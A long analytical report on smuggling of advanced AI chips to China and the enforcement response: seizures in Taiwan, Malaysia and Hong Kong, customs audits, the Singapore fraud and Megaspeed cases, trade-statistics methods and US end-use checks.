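The charges in August were for breach of trust and document forgery, plus a related case about money siphoned from a distributor. Prosecutors describe the chip exports as illegal but did not charge anyone with illegal export. Taiwan's Public Television Service explains why in a November 2026 report on a parliamentary hearing. Taiwan's list of restricted destinations includes China, but for China it covers only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, not the chips themselves, and there is no criminal penalty for exporting the chips.

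Customs could still demand a permit for the shipment to Japan, because Taiwan also has a general permit system for strategic high-tech goods. But prosecutors seeking prison sentences relied on the lies that the defendants had allegedly told to get the servers. They want five years for several defendants, so forgery is a serious enough charge. However, an exporter who bought B300 servers honestly and shipped them to China under an accurate description would have been much harder to prosecute, because there would have been no forgery to charge.

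The government has been working on this since at least June 2026, when TechNews reported that it was considering controls on AI chips above a certain level of computing power. A week later the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that drafting had begun but that several ministries had to agree, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. In October Kung confirmed that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list and make it a crime to send them to China. The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, noted that he gave no starting date. Legislators were still discussing the amendment at the November hearing.

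A threshold based on computing power would give prosecutors a clear offence, but it would be less useful to officers inspecting shipments, because they cannot measure a chip's speed from outside its crate. They would need an accurate model number and a list of the models above the limit.

### A car boot in Hong Kong

On July 28, 2026, Hong Kong officers stopped a private car leaving for Shenzhen and found about 225,000 electronic chips in its boot. Hong Kong Customs (2026) valued them at HK$6.25 million (about $800,000), or less than $4 a chip, so they were not AI processors. The notice does not identify the type of chip or the intended buyer.

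The case still shows how Hong Kong can prosecute chip smugglers. The driver and a passenger were each accused of attempting to export cargo missing from the vehicle's cargo list, an offence with a maximum penalty of seven years in prison and a HK$2 million fine. Prosecutors don't need to show that the chips were restricted, or even what they were. The same charge would apply to someone with undeclared H100s, but not to a trader who lists them truthfully.

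Customs attributed the stop to "risk assessment", which could mean anything from the car's crossing history to a tip.

### What repeated shipments do to the odds

Customs can detect most large smuggling networks even if it misses nearly every shipment. Suppose it has a 2% chance of catching any one shipment and a network sends 50. The chance that all 50 get through is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so customs has about a 64% chance of catching at least one. On average, though, 49 of the 50 shipments would still get through.

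The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. If investigators use the first seizure to shut the network down, they also prevent all its later shipments.

| Chance of catching each shipment | Chance of at least one catch in 50 | Average deliveries if the network carries on | Average deliveries if the first catch ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 49 | 31 |
| 5% | 92% | 47 or 48 | 18 |
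| 10% | 99% | 45 | 9 |

If inspections catch 10% of shipments, a follow-up investigation that ends the network cuts deliveries from 45 to nine. If they catch 2%, it cuts deliveries from 49 to 31, because the first catch tends to come late or not at all. More inspections and better investigations therefore make each other more effective. Raising the catch rate from 2% to 10% prevents only four more deliveries if the network can carry on under a new name, but 22 more if it can't.

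The Malaysian syndicate seems closer to the case in which the network keeps operating. If customs catches 2% of shipments, five seizures would imply about 250 shipments; at 10%, they would imply about 50. If the five were worth about RM100 million in total, or RM20 million each on average, the whole trade would be worth RM5 billion ($1.2 billion) at the lower catch rate and RM1 billion ($245 million) at the higher. Both figures are guesses, but five seizures could come from a small operation that customs watches closely or from a very large one that it rarely catches.

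The calculation also assumes that every shipment faces the same odds of seizure. In practice, officers who have caught a company once look for its name, which raises the odds until the smuggler registers a new company. Smugglers can also test a route with a small consignment before they risk a large one. Splitting a cargo into more shipments makes at least one seizure more likely but reduces the loss from each, so the expected share of goods lost stays the same.

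### How the seizures compare with the flow

The table compares the three announced batches of AI servers with Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Converting the servers to H100-equivalents takes some guesswork. The table assumes eight chips per server and counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s. It treats the October servers as B300s because of their price, and allows for the June servers being either H100s or B300s.

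| Seizure in 2026 | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keelung, May | 56 | 448 | 1,120 |
| Kuala Lumpur, June | 72 | 576 | 576 to 1,440 |
| Kuala Lumpur, October | 30 | 240 | 600 |
| Total | 158 | 1,264 | About 2,300 to 3,200 |

That is 0.5% to 0.7% of the 2025 estimate. The share would be 1.2% to 1.7% if the true flow was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range (189,000), and about 0.2% if it was at the top.

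All three seizures were in 2026, so their dates don't match those of the smuggling estimate. If smuggling had halved by then, the share seized would double to a little over 1%. The comparison also leaves out seizures by the exporting country. American agents seized roughly 1,500 chips in Operation Gatekeeper in 2025, many of them older or weaker than a B300. Adding them to the original comparison would still leave the share under 1%.

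The other cases linked to the Malaysian syndicate suggest that customs services also make seizures they never announce. But officers would have to have stopped 15 to 20 times as much hardware as they have announced for transit seizures to reach even 10% of Epoch AI's median. Some of those unannounced seizures would probably have become public through court cases, company filings or the traders who talk to journalists.

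The share was much higher within the Keelung scheme, where the authorities stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%. That rate can't be applied to the whole trade, because the figures leave out undiscovered networks. But the case shows how much one successful check can reveal, because once investigators had the suspects' records, they could account for the 74 servers that had already passed through customs.

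## What can be found by reopening old customs declarations?

Investigators can compare old declarations with other evidence to look for shipments that have already got past customs. In Singapore this has led to charges involving 917 servers, nearly six times as many as Malaysia and Taiwan announced stopping in 2026. But Singapore's police have announced freezing only a house and some bank balances, not servers. Old records are much more useful for exposing a scheme than for recovering the chips, and declarations alone rarely show where the chips ended up.

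### How an audit works

China's Customs Law and Customs Audit Regulations set the rules for post-clearance audits. Suppose a Shenzhen trading company bought 20 H200 servers in Hong Kong for 2 million yuan each and declared them as "computer components" at half that price.

The auditors first have to pick this company out of many thousands of importers. A sudden rise in its tax payments or a supplier that customs has caught before might draw their attention. They normally give three days' written notice of an audit, but a senior customs official can approve a surprise visit if the company might hide or destroy evidence.

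The officers then compare the declaration with records made by others. With approval, they can look up the company's bank accounts to check whether its transfers match the price it declared. In this case, they would find that the company had sent 40 million yuan to Hong Kong for goods it declared at 20 million. The company also had to issue VAT invoices when it resold the servers, and those may name the model. If any servers are still on its premises, officers can read the serial numbers. Tracing the rest to customers may take a police investigation.

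Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American export auditors make a similar comparison, matching the export licence against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the recipient's warehouse records. BIS already has the authority to do this, but they found it unclear how systematically it does. Its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. BIS can therefore add up the chips exporters have reported sending to a company over the years, but it may have no record of how many should be there today.

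In the Shenzhen example, the company would owe 2.6 million yuan in unpaid VAT. Customs can add a late fee of 0.05% a day, which comes to about 950,000 yuan after two years, and a fine of 30% to 200% of the unpaid tax. If the company lied, customs can treat the case as smuggling and confiscate the servers. The unpaid tax is 13 times the threshold for a criminal case against a company.

The penalties would have been much lower if the company had declared the full value under the same false description, because it would have paid all the tax. Under the regulations on customs penalties, the fine for a false description that only disrupts customs supervision is at most 30,000 yuan, less than 0.1% of what these servers cost. If the goods needed an import licence, the fine would be 5% to 30% of their value, or 2 million to 12 million yuan. It is unclear whether Beijing's case-by-case approvals for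 the H200 count as licences under these rules.

### How far back investigators can go

Chinese customs can normally audit a company's records for three years after releasing the goods. The period is longer for goods that entered under bond or with a tax reduction, because the three years start only when customs supervision ends. Other deadlines apply to collecting tax and punishing offenders.

| | China | United States |
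|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Three years for customs papers, 30 years for account books and vouchers | Five years |
| Recovering unpaid import tax | Three years, with no limit for smuggling | Five years, counted from discovery in cases of fraud |
| Imposing fines | Two years, or five if the offence endangers life, health or financial security | Five years |
| Bringing criminal charges | Five to 20 years, depending on the maximum sentence | Five years for most federal crimes |

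The Chinese limits come from the Customs Law and its audit regulations, the Tariff Law, the Administrative Penalty Law, the Criminal Law and the accounting rules. The American limits come from the Export Administration Regulations, the Tariff Act of 1930 and the general federal statutes of limitations. An American exporter's five-year period runs from the latest re-export or diversion it knows about, if there was one.

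These periods matter now because large-scale smuggling of H100s seems to have begun in early 2024. From early 2027, the first of those shipments will fall outside China's normal audit period. Chinese police could still open a smuggling case, but the importer may lawfully have thrown away the customs papers by then. Its ledgers should remain available for much longer, unless the company closes.

American prosecutors have more time for a routine case, and they often need it. The US arrested Greg Lui in October 2026 for allegedly sending servers worth about $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). For a single export in early 2023, the five-year limit on prosecution would expire in early 2028. In a conspiracy case, the period generally starts with the conspirators' last act, so prosecutors can often include older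 shipments. The record-keeping duty is less useful. It also applies to foreign companies that re-export American chips, but a shell company that ignored the licence requirement is unlikely to have kept proper records.

### The Tower Research investigation

The best-known Chinese case of this kind concerns a financial firm, and there is no sign that it involved AI accelerators. Tower Research Capital is a New York high-frequency trading firm, whose computers buy and sell automatically in fractions of a second. Chinese customs investigated whether processors and networking hardware that Tower had installed at the Shanghai Futures Exchange matched its customs declarations. The equipment was worth about $17 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*, which relays a Financial Times report.

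Customs told Tower to leave the hardware in the exchange's server room until the investigation was over, instead of seizing it. This preserved the main evidence, because an officer can compare the declared model with the machine in the rack, and an engineer can open the machine to see whether someone has changed its components. Tower faced possible fines and even criminal charges. No outcome seems to be public.

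The report did not specify the hardware. High-frequency traders commonly use chips that they can rewire for a single task, or that are made for only one, because these react faster than ordinary processors. Some chips of both kinds fall under US export controls, but the allegation was about what Tower had told Chinese customs.

The exchange may have cared more about trading speed than about tax. It lets only certified brokers connect directly to its servers, but people familiar with the market told the Financial Times that trading firms had been getting round this by building their own servers and installing them under the names of approved Chinese brokers. China's market regulator had also promised stricter oversight after a sell-off in 2024. A mismatched customs declaration would have given the authorities a simple way to act against custom-built trading hardware if they wanted to.

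A small mismatch would have been enough for a criminal case. At a VAT rate of 13%, a company reaches the 200,000-yuan threshold by undervaluing goods by about 1.5 million yuan. That is roughly $220,000, or 1.3% of the value of Tower's equipment.

Chinese customs could investigate AI servers in the same way, and the mismatch would be much easier to prove in a data centre full of undeclared B300s. But Tower was an unusually convenient target because it was a foreign firm with a known address and the equipment was still in an exchange's server room. A grey-market AI server may have had four owners since it crossed the border, and the current one may be a Chinese company whose work Beijing wants to continue.

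### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police charged people with lying to the companies that sold the servers, rather than with breaking American rules.

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip-off had not come from any foreign government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). By April 2026 the police had looked into 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth individual charged in relation to the case involving fraud* (2026).

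On February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia group of Singapore technology companies, and Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In April 2026, they also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. It also alleges that Li falsely told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

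In July 2026 prosecutors added money-laundering charges and, for the first time, charged the companies. Wei now faces 11 charges. The police accuse him of putting S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, that their clients will contest every charge. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, which may refer to how often the American rules changed. Those changes could help explain confusion about whether a sale needed a licence, but they are less obviously a defence to a charge of lying about who would use the servers.

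On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies where Shi held senior posts had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, the largest known quantity so far. Shi faces 41 money-laundering charges, which suggests investigators went through Aperia's sales one by one. The case now covers five people and six companies, and none seems to have had a verdict yet. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

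The type of chip in the 917 servers is still unconfirmed, but if each server held eight H100s, they contained 7,336 chips and were worth about $275 million. That is in the same range as the roughly $250 million of hardware that Epoch AI had attributed to Aperia several months before these charges.

The police allege that the buyer lied about who would use the servers, and preliminary investigations traced some servers only as far as Malaysia, according to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*. Prosecutors can win without proving that any servers went on to China, because the alleged lie was complete when the seller accepted the order. Forgery charges gave prosecutors in Taiwan the same advantage.

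### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is harder to investigate because the main evidence against it is a difference between two counts. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg article.

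Using trade records, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it told Bloomberg that it had since visited more warehouses, which held the missing hardware. The statements are hard to reconcile, because nothing should have been missing if the November checks were complete.

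A later Bloomberg finding suggests how this could have happened. When Nvidia told US officials how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If these are the same 50,000 chips, Nvidia's staff may have found every item on an incomplete list. That would be a bookkeeping failure, and the location of the other chips would still be unknown.

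Malaysian trade records then showed that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, which Nvidia makes for its 72-chip Blackwell racks. The shipments were worth about $787 million and would have filled about 244 racks. But Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. A joint statement from the US Commerce and Justice departments supports that date, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.

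Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but these can't plausibly explain $787 million of new chips. A server builder might have delivered racks from an older order, or sold them without telling Nvidia. Nvidia is also not a neutral witness, since Megaspeed has been a customer for its chips.

### Why the gap is a lead and not proof

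A difference in timing could explain part of the gap of 50,000. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, so it may include some or all of the GB300s that arrived that month. If Nvidia's staff visited before those GB300s arrived, the gap would fall to about 32,500.

Some of the remaining chips could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. Megaspeed could have returned faulty ones, which might appear in the import records but not in the catalogue. It could also have sold chips to another Malaysian company, which was often legal without a US licence before November 2026. The two counts may even have used different units. Nvidia combines two GPUs and a general-purpose processor into one module, so a clerk who counts modules will get half as many as one who counts GPUs. (The GB300 records work out at about $45,000 each, which looks like the price of one GPU.)

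The same gap would appear if Megaspeed had sent 50,000 chips to China. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but an investigator can use them to decide which company's warehouses, resale contracts and export declarations to examine.

Evidence from China could establish whether individual machines were smuggled there. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese loan records that list a GB300 rack as security for $14 million. Another record lists a GB200 server, also a Blackwell product, at the same Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence.

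If the serial number of a Shanghai rack matched one in Gigabyte's Malaysian shipping records, investigators could prove that the rack had moved, but they would still have to show who moved it. The size of the loan is also curious, because the 72 GPUs in a rack would be worth about $3.2 million at the value in Megaspeed's import records, less than a quarter of the loan. Either the borrower pledged other assets, or the lender valued the rack at Chinese grey-market prices.

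Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and in November 2026 announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### What Singapore could not verify

Singapore could not resolve the Megaspeed case, even though it had access to far more than trade totals. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains why. Police and customs opened the investigation in February 2025. They found that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and they wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

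Police could not answer that question from the companies' declarations in Singapore. They needed the sellers' records from the United States and import records from wherever the servers finally arrived. They asked Supermicro, which they say gave them "limited cooperation". In July 2025 they asked American officials to help get the company to cooperate. They have repeated the request several times since that September, but say they have still received little. In Taiwan, by contrast, Supermicro credits its own cooperation for two arrests.

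Supermicro's records might not have settled the count. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, another server builder. The ministry does not say which purchases it wanted Supermicro's help with.

Singapore impounded Alice Huang's passport in June 2025, on the day BIS officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check. Eight months later the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They issued her a warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on November 24 that the inquiry would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore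 investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any of the chips it imported. The ministry says it has never cleared either company of wrongdoing, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). This inquiry is probably the most useful customs search still available. If SpeedMatrix declared exports, the forms should give a recipient. If it declared none and can't produce the chips, it will have to explain why.

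On November 23, before the result was known, the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires sellers to get a licence before supplying them with controlled technology. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews. A risk is enough for a listing, while a criminal conviction would require proof that particular people knowingly broke the law. An unexplained gap of 50,000 chips therefore seems a good reason to stop selling to a company, even though it would be weak evidence in a criminal case.

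### Comparing two countries' trade figures

Economists have long used a similar comparison, called mirror statistics, to look for smuggling across a whole country. They compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. If Hong Kong records $100 million of exports to China and China records only $70 million of imports from Hong Kong, the missing $30 million may have entered under a false value, under another code or without a declaration.

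Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei ran the best-known test of the method in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes. The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax, so a product taxed at 30% would have a gap roughly a third larger than a similar product taxed at 20%.

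The gap was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. This effect was stronger when Fisman and Wei measured quantities instead of values. Importers also seem to have understated what the goods were worth.

Fisman and Wei compared products with different tax rates because a gap between reported exports and reported imports can have many innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't. Goods can also leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries record them in different years. These problems shouldn't be systematically worse for products with higher taxes, so a gap that rises with the tax rate is much better evidence of evasion than a gap alone.

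In a later paper, *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Wei examined Hong Kong's role as a middleman by comparing goods that other countries sent directly to mainland China with goods that went through Hong Kong. The share going through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs, although the detour did not legally reduce the tax. They tested other explanations, such as transport costs and the skills of specialised traders, and concluded that the route made evasion easier.

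Trade through Hong Kong also makes the statistics harder to read. Traders there add a margin, so the exporting and importing countries can record different values for the same goods. Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson, in *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade* (2004), found an average markup of 24% on Chinese goods that Hong Kong re-exported to other countries. China also generally records imports by country of origin, so goods that arrive from Hong Kong may not appear as imports from there.

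### Why the method is blunt for AI chips

Fisman and Wei's test depends on products having different tax rates. China generally charges no duty on imported computers and computer parts and applies the same 13% VAT to them, so there is little variation to compare. Smugglers misdescribe AI servers to avoid export controls and import limits, which are harder to measure than a tax rate.

The tariff codes are also too broad. A thousand smuggled B300 servers, at the American price of about $400,000 each, would be worth $400 million. If two countries trade $10 billion of servers and other computers a year under the same code, that is 4% of the total, which freight costs and timing alone could hide. Researchers can only guess at the chip model from the price per unit or per kilogram.

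If the exporter and importer both declare H200 boards as "adapters", the two countries' trade figures match, so comparing them won't reveal the smuggling. A gap appears only when the smuggler has a reason to lie on one side of the border but not the other.

China recorded $3.2 billion more in server trade with Malaysia than Malaysia did. Fisman and Wei studied a gap in the opposite direction, which arises when importers under-report goods to evade Chinese tax. The server gap may exist because smugglers feared questions in Malaysia but not in China, which would leave Malaysia's figure too low.

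If this explanation is right, the gap will become less useful. One broker says smugglers now have to disguise B300s on entry to China, which would remove those servers from the Chinese figures too. The gap could then shrink even if just as many servers get through, and a reader of the statistics might take that as evidence that enforcement was working.

Published statistics contain no company names either. A customs service that holds the individual declarations could identify the importers behind a suspicious total, but it would need the other country's declarations to see which shipments don't match. Malaysia and Singapore could agree to exchange declarations, but the United States and China are unlikely to.

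### When the evidence arrives late

A single discovery in old records can expose years of trade. Inspectors who stop a pallet at an airport usually learn only what was on it, but a company's ledger can show every supplier it paid and every customer it billed. Investigators can then look up those names in other declarations.

Much of that trade is over by the time anyone finds it. A server may already have done two years' work in a Chinese data centre, and neither Singapore nor the United States can enter the building to take it back. Chinese customs could, but it would be enforcing China's own rules and might decide that a fine was enough.

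The people and companies can disappear too. A pass-through company may have existed only for a few large orders, and once its owner closes it, there may be no one left to produce its invoices. Banks, airlines and server builders keep their own copies, so some record usually survives, but often in a country whose government has no duty to help. Singapore's experience with Supermicro suggests that even friendly governments can fail to get records from each other for more than a year.

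Investigators also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. On December 1, 2026, the Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said his country was struggling to enforce new rules because it lacked proper records of who its chip customers were, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names. With those names, Malaysian customs could compare what each company imported with what it later declared for export. This would give customs a short list of warehouses to visit while some of the chips might still be there.

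## Can anyone verify that exported chips stay where they were sent?

A customs record can show that a server arrived in Malaysia, but not that it is still there. To check, someone has to visit the building, ask for the chip back or use the chip itself to verify its location. The United States relies mainly on visits, usually with advance notice, and makes fewer than 2,000 a year for all controlled goods. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in the largest chip-smuggling case so far prepared for an inspection by setting out fake servers.

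### From notice to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. Pre-licence checks test whether a buyer is genuine before the goods leave, and post-shipment verifications test whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 54 pre-licence checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications across 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

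The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, gives the fullest public description of the procedure. Suppose BIS checks 40 servers that a California company shipped to a data centre in Malaysia. An analyst first picks the shipment by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. If a supervisor approves, the analyst asks the exporter for the licence, invoice and waybill, and for a description or photograph of the goods.

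The analyst then notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the inspecting officer agrees on a date through the US embassy. During the visit, the officer looks for the servers, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The analyst has five days after the visit to record the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

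A "favourable" rating means the company has the goods and is using them as the rules allow. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion, and the analyst should then open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

Export control officers, who are BIS staff posted at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of end-use checks in fiscal 2025. BIS sends special agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers, and other US government staff can also carry out checks. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites were private audits and did not count as end-use checks.

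US export filings do not include servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 should create a US record of many of these shipments.

### When someone refuses

American officers have no right to enter a building in another country, so they need the company's consent and usually the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits.

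If a company refuses, BIS rates the check unverified and should put the company on an internal watch list, which brings closer screening of future licence applications. BIS can also add the company to its public Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions for that customer, and must get a signed statement from it before sending controlled goods that require no licence.

Under a timetable BIS set in October 2022, it can start adding a company to the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which is much more restrictive.

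These penalties put pressure on a company that wants to keep buying American technology, but they have little effect on a pass-through company that has already forwarded its servers and can shut down.

BIS has also sometimes applied the penalties late or not at all. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reviewed all 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS analysts had left 15 of the companies off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. In another case, a supposed recipient in Hong Kong had ignored BIS's request and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

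Record-keeping was poor too. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 had no supporting documents in the official system. BIS staff could find no documents for seven of those 111, not even the trip report. Analysts were searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One analyst looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years.

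BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. It refused to set a suitable number of high-risk checks, arguing that a quota would encourage officers to rush. It also objected, fairly, to the finding that it checks less than 1% of exported items, since most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority. BIS cited the unfavourable or unverified ratings in almost 20% of Russia-related checks as proof that the checks work. But only 38 of the 676 checks, about 6%, found signs of a violation, and the rest of that 20% were checks that officers could not complete.

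### What BIS can afford

*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025. It had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, many covering several countries, according to draft legislation in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). If those 11 carried out 88% of the year's checks, they averaged about 147 each, or nearly three a week.

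Congress has since given BIS more money, and the Trump administration wants to expand the agency much further. The budget totals below come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the other figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), which is testimony by the head of BIS.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
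| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress decides the final amount, as Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) points out. Even the full $450 million would be less than a fifth of the alleged value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

At the 2025 pace, 65 officers could make roughly 9,600 checks a year. It is unclear whether that would be enough. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last planned its workforce agency-wide in 2016. More officers could make more visits, but they would still be easy to deceive if they gave notice and then counted labels.

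### The Supermicro replicas

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of its servers to China without licences. They are Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder who was also an executive vice-president and board member. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

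A pass-through company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers as if for its own use and sent most of them on, so it needed something to show anyone who came to check. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes non-working replicas that the conspirators allegedly packaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

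If the allegations are true, the inspection had two weaknesses. Counting the boxes and comparing the stickers with a list did not verify the servers themselves, and the people guiding the inspector had an interest in the result. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, test that the equipment works and examine labels for tampering. The strongest test is to switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with a secret code stored inside it, though this takes longer than reading a serial number.

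An inspection can do more harm than no inspection if the inspectors are fooled. A seller or regulator with doubts about a customer may stop asking questions after a favorable report, and the customer can use the report to support its next order.

The case also makes checks by the seller look less dependable. Supermicro had a compliance programme, but prosecutors say one of the conspirators sat on its board. An outside auditor would be harder for company insiders to influence, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do many of the checks it lacks the staff to do. No such system exists yet, and it would need rules to stop exporters from choosing the most lenient auditor.

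### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods the US could introduce within about a year and rated each against three kinds of opponent: state-linked buyers with plenty of money, commercial buyers using shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to divert goods. A "high" rating means all three would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated opponent could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone.

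| Method | How it works | In use for similar purposes? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records | Partly | Low | Not invasive |
| Site visits | Inspectors find the chips and check their serial numbers | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Fixed-camera video | Inspectors watch through cameras installed in the data centre | Partly | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
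| Guided video tours | Staff carry a camera and follow an inspector's instructions | Partly | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | The owner must send a particular chip to a US office at short notice | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based checks | Trusted servers time the chip's replies to their messages | No | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald say that these ratings are judgements. They did not test the methods by hiding chips to see which would find them. The "high" rating for site visits is hard to reconcile with the replicas, unless it refers to the demanding visits they recommend. Video inspections are cheaper than travel, but they worry that a company could use AI to generate convincing live video of a data centre. An inspector can make that harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold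 up a code.

With random return requests, BIS would pick a serial number from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office, instead of sending an inspector to the chip. A chip already in Shenzhen would be hard to bring back in time. Officials would check that the chip they received was the one requested, not a replica or a different chip with a copied serial number, and then return it.

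Data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this work, but that depends on how many chips BIS asks for. If it requested 5,000 a year from a fleet of a million, or 0.5%, the number of swaps would roughly double. The newest GPUs are also awkward to send back because they come in multi-chip modules.

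*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less favourable to mail-in inspections, ranking them and video below delay-based checks and physical visits. The two studies agree that no method is enough alone, and both favour delay-based checks across many chips, with visits to investigate anything suspicious.

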